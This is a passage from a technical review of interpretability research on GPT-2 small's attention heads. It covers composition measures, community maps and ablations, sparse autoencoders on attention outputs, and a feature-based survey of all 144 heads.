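In a small example, the residual stream has six perpendicular directions and each head uses three of them. The earlier head writes to directions 1, 2 and 3, and the later head reads directions 2, 3 and 4. Two principal angles are 0° and the third is 90°, so the kernel is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If each head has 90% of its squared weight on the direction it doesn't share and 5% on each of the two it does, the squared composition score is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the score is about 0.07.

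A second pair of heads shares only one direction, but that direction accounts for 90% of each head's squared weight. The pair's kernel is 1 and its composition score is 0.9, so the two measures rank the two pairs in opposite orders. Both orders are valid, because the kernel counts shared directions and the composition score measures how much the heads use them.

### Which known links the kernel finds

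For each measure, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 strongest links each to queries, keys and values. They then counted how many of these 60 links joined two of the 36 heads they had labelled, mostly from the name task. The count was 18 with the projection kernel and three with the composition score, and about four would be expected by chance.

Several of the kernel's strongest links match connections that researchers had found by running the model. S-inhibition head 8.10 has high scores with the queries of name mover 9.6 and backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. Previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 have high scores with the keys of induction heads. Head 10.7 also has a strong link to the queries of 11.10, which fits McDougall and colleagues' evidence that 11.10 responds to what 10.7 has done. The composition score also finds some links from previous-token heads to induction heads, but its top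 30 does not include the links from 8.10 to the name movers.

Across all pairs the two measures agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among the pairs that matter most, those in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. The composition score is also less stable than the kernel. After a standard simplification of the weights that doesn't change the model's output, the number of links between labelled heads fell from three to zero under the composition score and from 18 to 17 under the kernel.

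The kernel does much worse on links to values. Only one of its top 20, the link from head 10.0 to head 11.3, joins two labelled heads, and two other similarity measures did better. The comparison also favors measures that find heads people have already studied, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships outside the name task.

### Head 4.7, a hub and a possible "Identity Head"

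Head 4.7, which has no label from the name task, stood out in the kernel's diagram. To measure this, Yamagiwa and colleagues took each earlier head, found the later head whose values overlapped most with its output, and added the overlap to that later head's total. Head 4.7 had the highest total in the model, even though only the 48 heads in layers 0 to 3 can send it anything. They then reversed the calculation. For each later head, they found the earlier head whose output overlapped most with its keys, and added the overlap to that earlier head's total. Head 4.7 again came first, and it came third as a source for both queries and values.

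A head that reads what many earlier heads write, and writes where many later heads read, might be passing information along at a single position, which would require it to attend to the current token. Yamagiwa and colleagues call heads that attend mostly to the current token Identity Heads, because their attention patterns are close to an identity matrix. They score each head by the average attention weight from each position to itself, measured on the same repeated random tokens as their induction scores.

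| Head | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on its own position | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.900 | 0.826 | 0.639 | 0.358 | 0.235 |

Head 4.7 ranks sixth and is the only head in the top seven that comes after layer 1. But it gives almost two thirds of its attention to other positions, so its pattern is far from an identity matrix, and the label fits head 0.3 much better.

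It is also unclear what such a relay would achieve, since the residual stream already carries every earlier head's output forward at the same position. Yamagiwa and colleagues say further work is needed to separate the head's contribution from the stream's. They did not ablate 4.7 or test whether it copies what it reads. "Hub" is a sound description of its weights. "Identity Head" meets only the "scored" standard, with a low score, and is not the only label for this head.

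### Channels one or two directions wide

The kernel gives all 64 directions equal weight, but some links between heads may use only one or two. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads known to interact on the name task didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. They therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each reading one direction and writing one, and scored the components separately.

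The links became much clearer. One component of S-inhibition head 8.6 had a link to the queries of name mover 9.9 that scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two dominant components linking it to the S-inhibition heads' values. No similarly narrow channel from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads was found with this method.

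Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights. Deleting the dominant component from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for attending to the right name by 7% to 14%, though deleting it from 7.3 had little effect. They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the one direction its component writes. Depending on the multiple, head 9.9 avoided either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. This direction came from the weights and held no information about the sentence, so it must signal a position and not a particular name. The original study of the name task had inferred such a position signal but could not determine its form.

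The same components matter outside the name task. In one test, the model read a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one object missing, and had to name the missing object. When Merullo and colleagues set three of the components to suit the position of the right answer, accuracy on lists of three rose from 64% to 86%. On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a repeat would be wrong. This suggests that the heads have a broader role than tracking people, but the researchers did not measure how much of the heads' effect that role explains.

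### A map of all the links

Wang returned to the composition score for whole heads and extended it to every part of the model, including the MLPs' individual neurons. Most pairs of trained heads score well above or below chance, as measured by random rotation. For links to keys, 55% of pairs score at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% at least two below, compared with 2% each in an untrained model of the same shape. For links to values, 25% score above chance and 65% below. Nobody knows why so many heads read less from earlier heads than chance would predict.

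Scores above chance are therefore too common to single out a link. Wang instead compared each link with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and kept only those scoring far above the typical link, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%.

A standard algorithm then sorted the heads into communities, with denser links within communities than between them. It placed 133 heads in five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19, and the other 11 fell outside the main network. Ten runs from different random starts gave broadly similar but not identical communities, and one run produced six. In every run, the five strongest induction heads were in the same community, along with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0. In the run that Wang used, this community had 30 heads, including 4.11.

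The links are often long, with a median of five layers between the two heads. Wang reads this as evidence that heads communicate across much of the model. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found long links using the composition score, some from layer 1 to layer 11, but thought these links obscured the flow of information from layer to layer. We can't tell from the weights which interpretation is right.

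### Removing a community

To test whether the 30-head community performs induction, Wang mean-ablated it and measured how much induction gain fell. Induction gain is how much better the model does on the second copy of a random block than on the first. For comparison, Wang did the same with five random sets of heads, each matched to the community in the number of heads per layer. The table also gives the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

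| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Rise in text loss | Gain destroyed by random sets: highest | Gain destroyed by random sets: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 members | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 | 36.1% | 5.6% |
| All members except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 | 3.5% | 2.8% |
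| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 | 4.9% | 1.9% |

Removing the whole community left the loss on the first block almost unchanged, at about 12.4, but raised the loss on its copy from 0.21 to 11.76, so the model had almost stopped copying. Removing only the five induction heads preserved more than a third of the original drop in loss from the first block to its copy, so the heads with the clearest induction patterns are only part of the mechanism.

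The middle rows also help explain why removing 4.11 alone does so little. Removing it reduces the gain by 1.9% and removing the other 24 members reduces it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%, so head 4.11 and some of the others must be able to substitute for each other. These others may include weaker previous-token heads that can also supply the induction heads' keys, though the experiment didn't identify which members matter. Removing one of the random sets used as a control for the 24 reduced the gain more than removing the 24 did, so useful heads are not confined to the community.

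This is good evidence that the map groups heads that work together on copying. It is weaker evidence that anyone needed the map to find them, because Wang didn't compare the community with 30 heads chosen for their induction and previous-token scores. The community must also do other things, because loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, which increases perplexity by about two thirds.

Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and did not test the other four. For most of the 103 heads in those four, the map lists likely partners but no role. Even the 30-head community contains two name movers alongside the induction heads, so we can't infer what a head does from its community.

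### Possible links and links in use

Wang describes the map as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic". Two heads may be well aligned, yet the earlier one may pass little or no information to the later one if it rarely writes along the shared directions, or if the later head rarely attends to the positions where it writes along them.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) measured composition while the model processed 100 name prompts. Looking only at heads from layer 1 onwards, it found an S-inhibition head among the sources of the name movers' input every time, with a median rank of 4. It found a duplicate-token head among the S-inhibition heads' sources 97% of the time, with a median rank of 2. The model therefore uses these links on the task. When the analysis included layer 0, heads 0.1 and 0.10 took the top two ranks almost everywhere, but they did the same on control prompts with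 no repeated name. These two heads write at every position, so even a link that carries information may have nothing to do with the task.

Both overlap measures also ignore sign, so they can't show whether a strong link to a head's queries increases or decreases its attention to a token. McDougall and colleagues recovered the sign for 141 names by combining the name movers' output weights with the attention weights of heads in layers 10 and 11. When a name mover writes a name, the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup name movers attend less to it.

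### Reading a head's outputs from its weights

Overlap scores don't show what information passes between heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for the vocabulary tokens closest to each head's output subspace. The closest tokens were personal pronouns for head 9.4, punctuation such as "?" and "!" for 8.5, and many words about politics for 10.6. But they found no meaningful pattern matching these lists in the heads' outputs on web text.

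A more direct method treats a head as a table that scores every pair of input and output tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) computes this table by multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, then tests it against lists of known pairs, such as countries and their capitals. A head normally counts as implementing a relation if it ranks the right output among its top few for at least 15% of the pairs. In larger models, removing the heads that the method identified usually hurt performance on the corresponding task much more than removing random heads.

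Their full survey of 20 relations covers six models, including GPT-2 XL but not GPT-2 small. They used GPT-2 small only to check the method against earlier work. The method correctly classified the known name movers and negative name movers as heads that copy or suppress names, and found 25 more heads that do something similar. It ignores the QK circuit, so it can't show when a head would attend to a name. It also works poorly in early layers, whose outputs may not correspond to vocabulary tokens. Without an ablation on a task that uses them, the 25 extra heads count only as "scored" for copying or suppressing names.

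## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs: how they work and how far to trust them

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to list what an attention head writes on ordinary text. Weight tables show only what a head could write, and task studies show only what it contributes on a few chosen prompts. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the features from the data, without researchers specifying them in advance. Researchers then try to work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it is active.

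In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained an SAE for each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers. They later used these SAEs to inspect all 144 heads and assign them roles, so any flaws in the SAEs carry over to those roles.

### From 12 heads to a few features

Kissane and colleagues take each head's mixture of values, a vector of 64 numbers, before $W_O$ expands it. They join the vectors from a layer's 12 heads into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers. The SAE approximates this vector:

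$$z = \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(z), \qquad f_i(z) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot z + c_i)$$

Each $d_i$ is a unit vector giving a feature's direction, and $f_i(z)$ is how active the feature is. The vector $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon(z)$ is the part of $z$ that the SAE doesn't rebuild. The encoder weights $w_i$ and the constant $c_i$ determine when the feature is active. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and this penalty pushes most activations to zero.

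Each dictionary has 24,576 features, or 49,152 in layers 5 and 7, but about 20 or fewer are active at a typical position. The SAEs were trained on 128-token stretches of OpenWebText, so their training data included no examples of heads attending over longer distances.

Joining the heads' outputs lets one SAE represent a feature spread over several heads, which a separate SAE for each head could not do. Working before $W_O$ keeps the heads separate, because each head has its own 64 entries in $z$ and the model adds the heads' outputs together only after $W_O$.

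### Linking a feature to a head

Each feature direction consists of 12 slices, one for each head. Head attribution is the length of one head's slice divided by the sum of the lengths of all 12:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\|d_{i,j}\|}$$

Feature 29342 in layer 7, for example, has an attribution of 0.49 to head 7.9, about six times the 0.083 (1/12) that each head would score if all 12 slices had the same length. The feature depends on this head more than 0.49 might suggest. If the other 11 heads shared the remaining 0.51 equally, they would score 0.046 each, and head 7.9's slice would account for about 91% of the feature's squared length.

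Other features cannot be clearly attributed to one head. On Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature, an automated labeller describes feature 14031 in layer 2 as "people's names". Its largest attribution is only 0.23, to head 2.2, followed by 0.17 to head 2.4 and 0.16 to head 2.9. Feature 9512 in layer 7 has attributions of 0.06 to 0.10 to every head. It is active so rarely that Neuronpedia gives its frequency as 0.000%, yet its page has two automated explanations, including "the word 'go'", so automated labels need checking.

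Head attribution depends only on the SAE's weights. To see which heads activate a feature on a particular text, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution (DFA), which relies on the fact that the encoder's input is a simple sum over heads. Leaving out constants, the activation at position $t$, before negative values become zero, is:

$$w_i \cdot z = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_{i,j} \cdot z_j = \sum_{j=1}^{12}\sum_{s \le t} A^{(j)}_{ts}\; w_{i,j} \cdot v_{j,s}$$

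Here $z_j$ is head $j$'s output, $A^{(j)}_{ts}$ is its attention from position $t$ to position $s$, and $v_{j,s}$ is its value at $s$. The first sum gives each head's contribution, and the second divides that contribution among the tokens the head attends to.

The same approach can trace a feature back through earlier layers. In the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", one layer-3 feature active at "She" traces back to "anda", the second token of "Amanda". At that position, an SAE trained on the residual stream has a feature for names ending in "anda". The tracing can't continue through MLPs because they are not linear. It also takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to "anda".

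### How good are the reconstructions?

To measure how much an SAE preserves, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss. They compared the result with the loss after zero-ablating the layer:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Two of the researchers also inspected 30 random features from each layer. For each one, they looked at the 20 texts on which it was most active, a sample of texts with weaker activity, and the tokens it promoted. They counted a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern throughout.

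| Layer | Average features active | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
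| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

The loss figures can make an SAE look better than it is because they use zero ablation as the baseline. Zero ablation removes even the constant part of a layer's output, which an SAE could restore with $b$, without using any features.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, zero ablation raises it to 4.0, and mean ablation raises it to only 3.3. If the SAE's reconstruction gives a loss of 3.15, it has recovered 85% of the loss relative to zero ablation but only 50% relative to mean ablation. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting the raw losses as well.

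The interpretability figures exclude "dead" features, which are almost never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025; not the group that studied the name task) suggests why attention SAEs tend to have many of these. The paper measures the effective rank of a layer's output, which is roughly the number of directions the output uses substantially. This was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across several model families, including GPT-2.

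An SAE's features normally start in random directions, so many may point in directions in which the attention output rarely varies. In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, outputs with a lower effective rank had more dead features. Starting the features in directions in which the outputs do vary, and changing the training algorithm, reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features. The researchers say they have not established why low rank and dead features go together.

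Their analysis also found that $W_O$ partly causes the low rank, because it shrinks some directions much more than others. Head attribution measures slices before $W_O$ is applied, so a feature may have a long slice for a head and still add little to the residual stream.

### The main kinds of feature

Kissane and colleagues repeatedly found three families of features, which they examined most closely in GELU-2L, a model with two layers.

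Induction features predict a particular token because it followed the current token earlier. One such feature is active at the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black" and raises the logit of "board". After "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", the model gives "board" a high probability, but the feature is active only if "chalkboard" has already appeared. When the researchers ablated the feature, 82% of the rise in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. One induction head, 1.6, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, a 2024 post by the same group, traced the feature further back and found that it also depended on the output of a previous-token head in layer 0.

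There are hundreds of these features, each for a different token. In GELU-2L, 586 features had an attribution of at least 0.6 to head 1.6, and 450 of them passed an automated test for induction, compared with only three of 500 comparison features. A similar search in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using attribution to head 6.9, found 158 candidates, of which 117 passed. If the model has a separate feature for every token it might copy, even a dictionary of 49,152 features is too small, since the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

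Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end. One is active in questions that start with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation, and all three mainly move information from "Which". But *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* reports that when a text contains two instances of "Which", one head attends mostly to the later one and another attends about equally to both.

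Wider context features stay active through most of a text. A feature for texts about pets, for example, can depend on one head that attends to earlier words such as "dog" and "canine".

GPT-2 small also has features for repeated tokens (largest attribution to head 3.0), the next item in a series (9.1), names (9.6 and 9.9) and copy suppression (10.7). These attributions match the roles that other methods had found for those heads. A less expected feature in layer 9 predicts "half" after phrases such as "two and a".

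The labels for all these features are most reliable when the features are strongly active. At low activation, the "board", "Which" and pets features also respond to text that doesn't fit their descriptions.

### What the position signal encodes

The original study of the name task found that the induction heads help signal which name to avoid by indicating its position, but it did not establish how they encode that position. To find out, Kissane and colleagues zero-ablated the layer 5 features one at a time at the second mention of the repeated name. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated.

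All three features activate on repeated tokens, depending on whether the earlier copy came before or after "and". In "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave", the important features activate on a repeated token whose earlier copy came before "and". If the sentence starts "After Mary and John", the important feature activates on a repeated token whose earlier copy came after "and". Layers 3 and 6 have similar features.

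Part of this is what an induction head would produce anyway, since in the first sentence it attends from the second "John" to "and".

Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without SAEs. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts, and scored the result on a scale from 0% for zero-ablating those outputs to 100% for leaving them intact. When the altered prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the name, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the score was 93%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", the score was 43%.

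The signal therefore can't just be the name's absolute position, its distance from the repeat or its order among the names. But the researchers go too far in claiming that position relative to "and" solely determines the signal. Other substitutes for "and" gave scores from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", so some words preserve much more of the signal than others. Heads in layers 0 and 3 that also detect the repeat kept their original outputs throughout, which may have raised all the scores.

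The features also change the account of what happens after layer 5. Kissane and colleagues followed the signal from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this route's contribution to the attention score. When "John" comes second, the signal reduces attention to the name after "and", as the term "S-inhibition" implies. When "John" comes first, the signal increases attention to the name after "and", which is now "Mary". So in half of the sentence types, this route directs attention towards the right name as well as away from the wrong one.

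### Where the reconstructions fail

Kissane and colleagues could not trace the whole name circuit this way because the SAEs lose too much information in some layers. When they replaced one layer's output at a time with its reconstruction, the logit difference stayed close to normal for layers 1 to 6, fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8, and rose for layers 9 to 11. The rise was probably a sign of damage, because the model's predictions as a whole changed so much.

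The six layers that failed contain 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, including every S-inhibition head and every kind of name mover. Layer 0 is the clearest example of good general quality figures failing to predict performance on this task. Its loss recovered, 99%, is the highest in the table, and 97% of its sampled features seemed interpretable, but its reconstruction damages performance.

Kissane and colleagues suspect that the late SAEs lack features for copy suppression, which would explain why the logit difference rises. They also suggest that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that these features would be hard to learn because each would be rare in ordinary text. They did not test either explanation.

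### Comparing SAEs with features built by hand

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained their own SAEs on the heads in the name circuit and compared them with features built from known facts about each prompt. These facts were the right name, the repeated name and which came first. To build a feature for "the right name is Mary", they averaged a head's activations over all prompts where that was true and subtracted the average over all prompts. Adding one such vector for each fact to the overall average gives an approximation of the activation $a(p)$ on prompt $p$:

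$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{right name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

These reconstructions preserved the model's performance well, as did those from standard SAEs trained only on name prompts. SAEs trained on OpenWebText did not preserve it well, even though many of their features had clear interpretations. This supports Kissane and colleagues' finding that a layer's features can be easy to interpret and still leave out what the model needs for a task.

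A harder test changed one fact by replacing one feature with another, then checked whether the model made the same prediction as with real activations from a prompt where that fact was different. Standard SAEs did much worse than the hand-built features. Two newer designs, gated and top-K SAEs, nearly matched the hand-built features. But their success is weak evidence about SAEs trained on general text, because they too had trained only on name prompts, and the top-K version used exactly three active features, the same as the number of facts.

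Makelov and colleagues also found a systematic distortion in how SAEs represent the queries of name mover 10.0. These queries carry both the right name and the repeated name, and removing either changed the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the best SAEs had a recognisable feature for 85% of the right names and only 10% of the repeated ones. The signal for the right name is slightly stronger, and when the researchers weakened it, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that a head doesn't carry the information.

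The other distortion affected the order of the names, which has only two possible values. The SAEs often split it into ten or more features, each active on a different small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Someone who counted those features without knowing the task could easily conclude that the head was doing several unrelated things.

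## The inspection of all 144 heads through their features

Attention tests and task studies leave many of GPT-2 small's heads without a label, because nobody thought of a test that would single them out. Robert Krzyzanowski, who led the SAE work with Connor Kissane, instead went through all 144 heads, reading the ten features that depend most on each head and writing a short note on what those features have in common. Krzyzanowski posted the results under the username robertzk in *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (2024), and they then appeared in the paper by Kissane and colleagues.

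### Choosing ten features for each head

To describe head 8.1, for example, Krzyzanowski sorted the features in the layer 8 dictionary by their head attribution to 8.1 and kept the top ten. For each one, a web page showed the texts on which the feature is most active, the earlier tokens it draws on, and the next tokens it promotes. If several of the ten shared a theme, that theme became the head's description. All ten features for head 6.9 were induction features. For head 7.9, eight of the ten concerned reasoning or justification, and they drew on words such as "believe", "which" and "clearly".

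Ten features per head is a small sample. The 12 dictionaries contain 344,064 features, though many are dead, and the survey covers at most 1,440 of them. The ranking also favours features that belong almost entirely to one head. It doesn't account for how often a feature is active or how much it affects the model's predictions, and it leaves out anything a head does jointly with other heads. A head's top ten features may therefore be a poor guide to most of what it does.

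Head attribution is also a shortcut. A more direct measure is the share of the variance in a feature's activation that comes from each head, calculated by running the model on text, but this takes more computing. The two measures were correlated on the heads that Krzyzanowski compared, but for a few, such as 8.5, they gave different top features. The published description of 8.5, which links it to paired constructions such as "either A or B", is therefore less certain than most. Krzyzanowski recommends the variance measure to anyone who repeats the survey.

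The descriptions are also quick judgements by one person, Krzyzanowski, who calls the method a rough heuristic that probably doesn't capture a head's role completely. The full set is in an online spreadsheet, written in very abbreviated notes. McCormick (2025), who studied the same model independently in *Patterns and Messages*, could not understand most of them.

Working upwards from layer 0, Krzyzanowski found 39 heads with surprising groups of features that had not appeared in any earlier head. This figure measures the variety of behaviour in the model, not how many heads have a clear role. It excludes heads with an obvious role that an earlier head also had, and it can include a head for one unusual theme even if the rest of its features make no sense together.

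### From single words to concepts, and back to grammar

In layers 0 to 3, most of the features respond to single tokens, such as "of" or a Roman numeral, or to two-token phrases, such as "S" and whatever comes after it. Some already track a topic, including six of the top ten features for head 0.8, one of which is for text about cars. Layers 2 and 3 also have features for short phrases, such as "never been", and for entities such as courts and governments.

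More complex grammar appears from layer 4 onwards, along with groups of active verbs such as "do" and "share". Krzyzanowski found layers 5 and 6 the hardest to interpret, apart from their induction heads. In the random samples described earlier, however, the features of these two layers were easier to interpret than those of layer 8, so the difficulty may lie more in finding a role that a head's features share than in interpreting each feature.

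Layers 7 and 8 have features for reasoning, for decisions and actions, and for time, distance and quantity. The most abstract groups are in layer 9, where head 9.0 has features for things like what people do with their eyes and what is happening to time. Layer 10 still has some complex themes, including counterfactuals, but layer 11 mostly makes grammatical adjustments and completes two-token phrases.

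This rise and fall in abstraction is Krzyzanowski's impression, and no one scored the features for abstraction. Simple features also persist throughout the model, including late-layer features for single tokens and for completing web addresses.

The table lists the heads that Kissane and colleagues single out, plus head 11.4, which appears only in robertzk's post.

| Layer | Common themes of the heads' top features |
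|---|---|
| 0 | **0.1**: the word "of" (top six features). **0.5**: repeated tokens. **0.9**: long-range context, such as headlines and lists |
| 1 | **1.5**: series or pairs. **1.8**: long-range context, with very weak attribution |
| 2 | **2.0**: short phrases after words such as "not" and "never". **2.3**: short phrases after words such as "both", "every" and "before". **2.5**: subjects of directions ("under") and logical relations ("both A and B"). **2.7**: several kinds of context. **2.9**: an entity, then what it did |
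| 3 | **3.0**: repeated tokens. **3.2**: subjects of words such as "so", "such" and "by". **3.6**: government bodies; extremes. **3.11**: order, completeness and extremes |
| 4 | **4.5**: what is typical or extreme. **4.7**: repeated tokens, weakly. **4.11**: the previous token |
| 5 | **5.1**: long-prefix induction. **5.5**: induction |
| 6 | **6.3**: active verbs after a comma. **6.5**: reaching agreement. **6.7**: local context, such as payment or vegetation. **6.9**: induction. **6.11**: endings of particular verbs and phrases |
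| 7 | **7.2**: non-standard induction. **7.5**: many themes, including family relationships. **7.8**: how things are going, or a particular action. **7.9**: reasoning and justification. **7.10**: induction |
| 8 | **8.1**: copying prepositions. **8.5**: paired constructions. **8.8**: comparisons of quantity or time |
| 9 | **9.0**: specific abstract concepts. **9.2**: topics such as death, discrimination and safety. **9.9**: copying, usually of names, with some induction. **9.10**: joining words, as in "from X to" |
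| 10 | **10.1**: physical or spatial properties ("up", "full", "hard"). **10.4**: separators, such as the colon in a time. **10.5**: counterfactuals and tense ("if", "would", "had"). **10.6**: official titles. **10.10**: completing capital letters, with some context. **10.11**: certain conceptual relationships |
| 11 | **11.3**: long-range context, possibly to adjust confidence. **11.4**: copying single letters |

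Head 8.1 is one of the clearest new cases. In all of its top ten features, the head seems to attend to an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and the feature raises the logit of that preposition. Krzyzanowski suggests it may be a "preposition mover", a counterpart of the name movers. It is one of 14 heads whose top ten features all seemed closely related.

For 8.1 and most of the other new entries, the features are the only evidence, so these roles count only as "described". The researchers tested 10.2, one of the heads with more than one role, by ablation. For some others, they searched web text automatically for the behaviour they expected, and the results were messy. The initial descriptions were often too broad. For instance, a head labelled "succession" might continue only series of whole numbers.

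### Checks against heads with known roles

The best reason to take the descriptions seriously is that many of them agree with earlier findings, and that Krzyzanowski mostly didn't know in advance which heads other researchers had studied. The post by robertzk lists nine matches:

- induction heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10
- previous-token head 4.11
- duplicate-token head 3.0
- successor head 9.1
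- copy-suppression head 10.7

The five induction heads are also the five that score highest on repeated random tokens. This agreement is impressive because reading features from web text and measuring attention on random tokens are very different methods. Head 4.11 likewise has by far the highest previous-token score.

Other matches are missing from the list. Head 0.5 has the highest duplicate-token score in the model, and nine of its top ten features respond to repeated tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also finds that head 0.5 is the strongest duplicate-token head by behaviour, at 0.72. Head 1.5 has features for series and pairs, which fits the sequence study, where the head linked months to months and numerals to numerals.

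Two of the four heads that copy initials into acronyms also have descriptions about letters. Nine of the ten features for 11.4 involve copying a single letter from the context, and 10.10 completes capital letters. A third, 8.11, is not among the notable heads, but McCormick found similar behaviour in it using a different method. McCormick ran the model on "The baseball player hit a home run" and looked for the vocabulary tokens closest to what each head would copy from each word. For 8.11, these were often names with the same first letter as the word, such as "Robinson" and "Rodriguez" for "run". McCormick found this peculiar, but it is roughly what one would expect from a head that carries initials. However, this evidence comes from only one sentence, and none of its tokens attended to the others through this head.

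### What the survey missed

Kissane and colleagues report finding two of the three induction heads already known in layers 5 and 6. They don't name the third, and their count is hard to reconcile with their own table, which has three induction heads in those layers. They may not have counted head 5.1, because it turned out to be an unusual kind of induction head.

The results were worse for previous-token heads. Head 2.2, which Wang and colleagues found alongside 4.11 in the name circuit, is not on the list of matches. Four more heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues class as previous-token heads (2.5, 2.9, 3.2 and 3.6) have descriptions that concern meaning or grammar.

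These descriptions need not conflict. If a head attends to the previous token, many of its features will be active just after a particular kind of word, such as the name of a government body. Someone who groups those features by meaning will write "an entity, then what it did", as Krzyzanowski did for head 2.9, and may never notice that the head always attends to the previous token. An attention score would show where the head attends, but not that its features involve entities.

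Head 4.7 is harder to explain. Krzyzanowski called it a weak or non-standard duplicate-token head, but its duplicate-token score on random tokens is below 0.05. Neither this label nor "Identity Head" has much support. Head 0.1 is on every published list of duplicate-token heads, but its features show a second kind of behaviour, with the top six all responding to "of". This may partly explain why ablating the head does more damage on sentences without a repeated word.

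Several heads from the name circuit have descriptions unrelated to their role in it. S-inhibition head 7.9 has features for reasoning, and backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6 have features for spatial properties and official titles. Krzyzanowski suggests that the name task may not be these heads' main job, which is plausible because sentences like those in the task are rare in ordinary text. But the SAEs for layers 7 to 11 reconstruct the model's behaviour on the name task badly, so the relevant features may instead be missing from the dictionaries. The survey's results are consistent with both explanations.

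Some entries, such as the one for head 11.3, establish little. Yamagiwa and colleagues list the head as a backup name mover, while the survey describes it as tracking long-range context. On the baseball sentence, McCormick found that what the head would copy from almost any word resembled baseball vocabulary, which fits with it carrying the topic forward. But again, no later word attended to those positions. The suggestion that 11.3 also adjusts the model's confidence is a guess.

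### Two kinds of induction head in layer 5

The survey's most useful result is a possible difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, two strong induction heads in the same layer, one of which might otherwise seem redundant. The top features for 5.5 mostly need one matching token, whereas those for 5.1 need at least two.

Suppose "New York Times" appears early in an article. If "New York" appears again, two tokens match, and heads 5.1 and 5.5 should both attend to "Times". If the later text has "in York", only "York" matches. Head 5.5 should still attend to "Times", but 5.1 should attend to it very little. Kissane and colleagues call 5.5's behavior short-prefix induction and 5.1's long-prefix induction, where the prefix is the run of matching tokens before the one to be copied.

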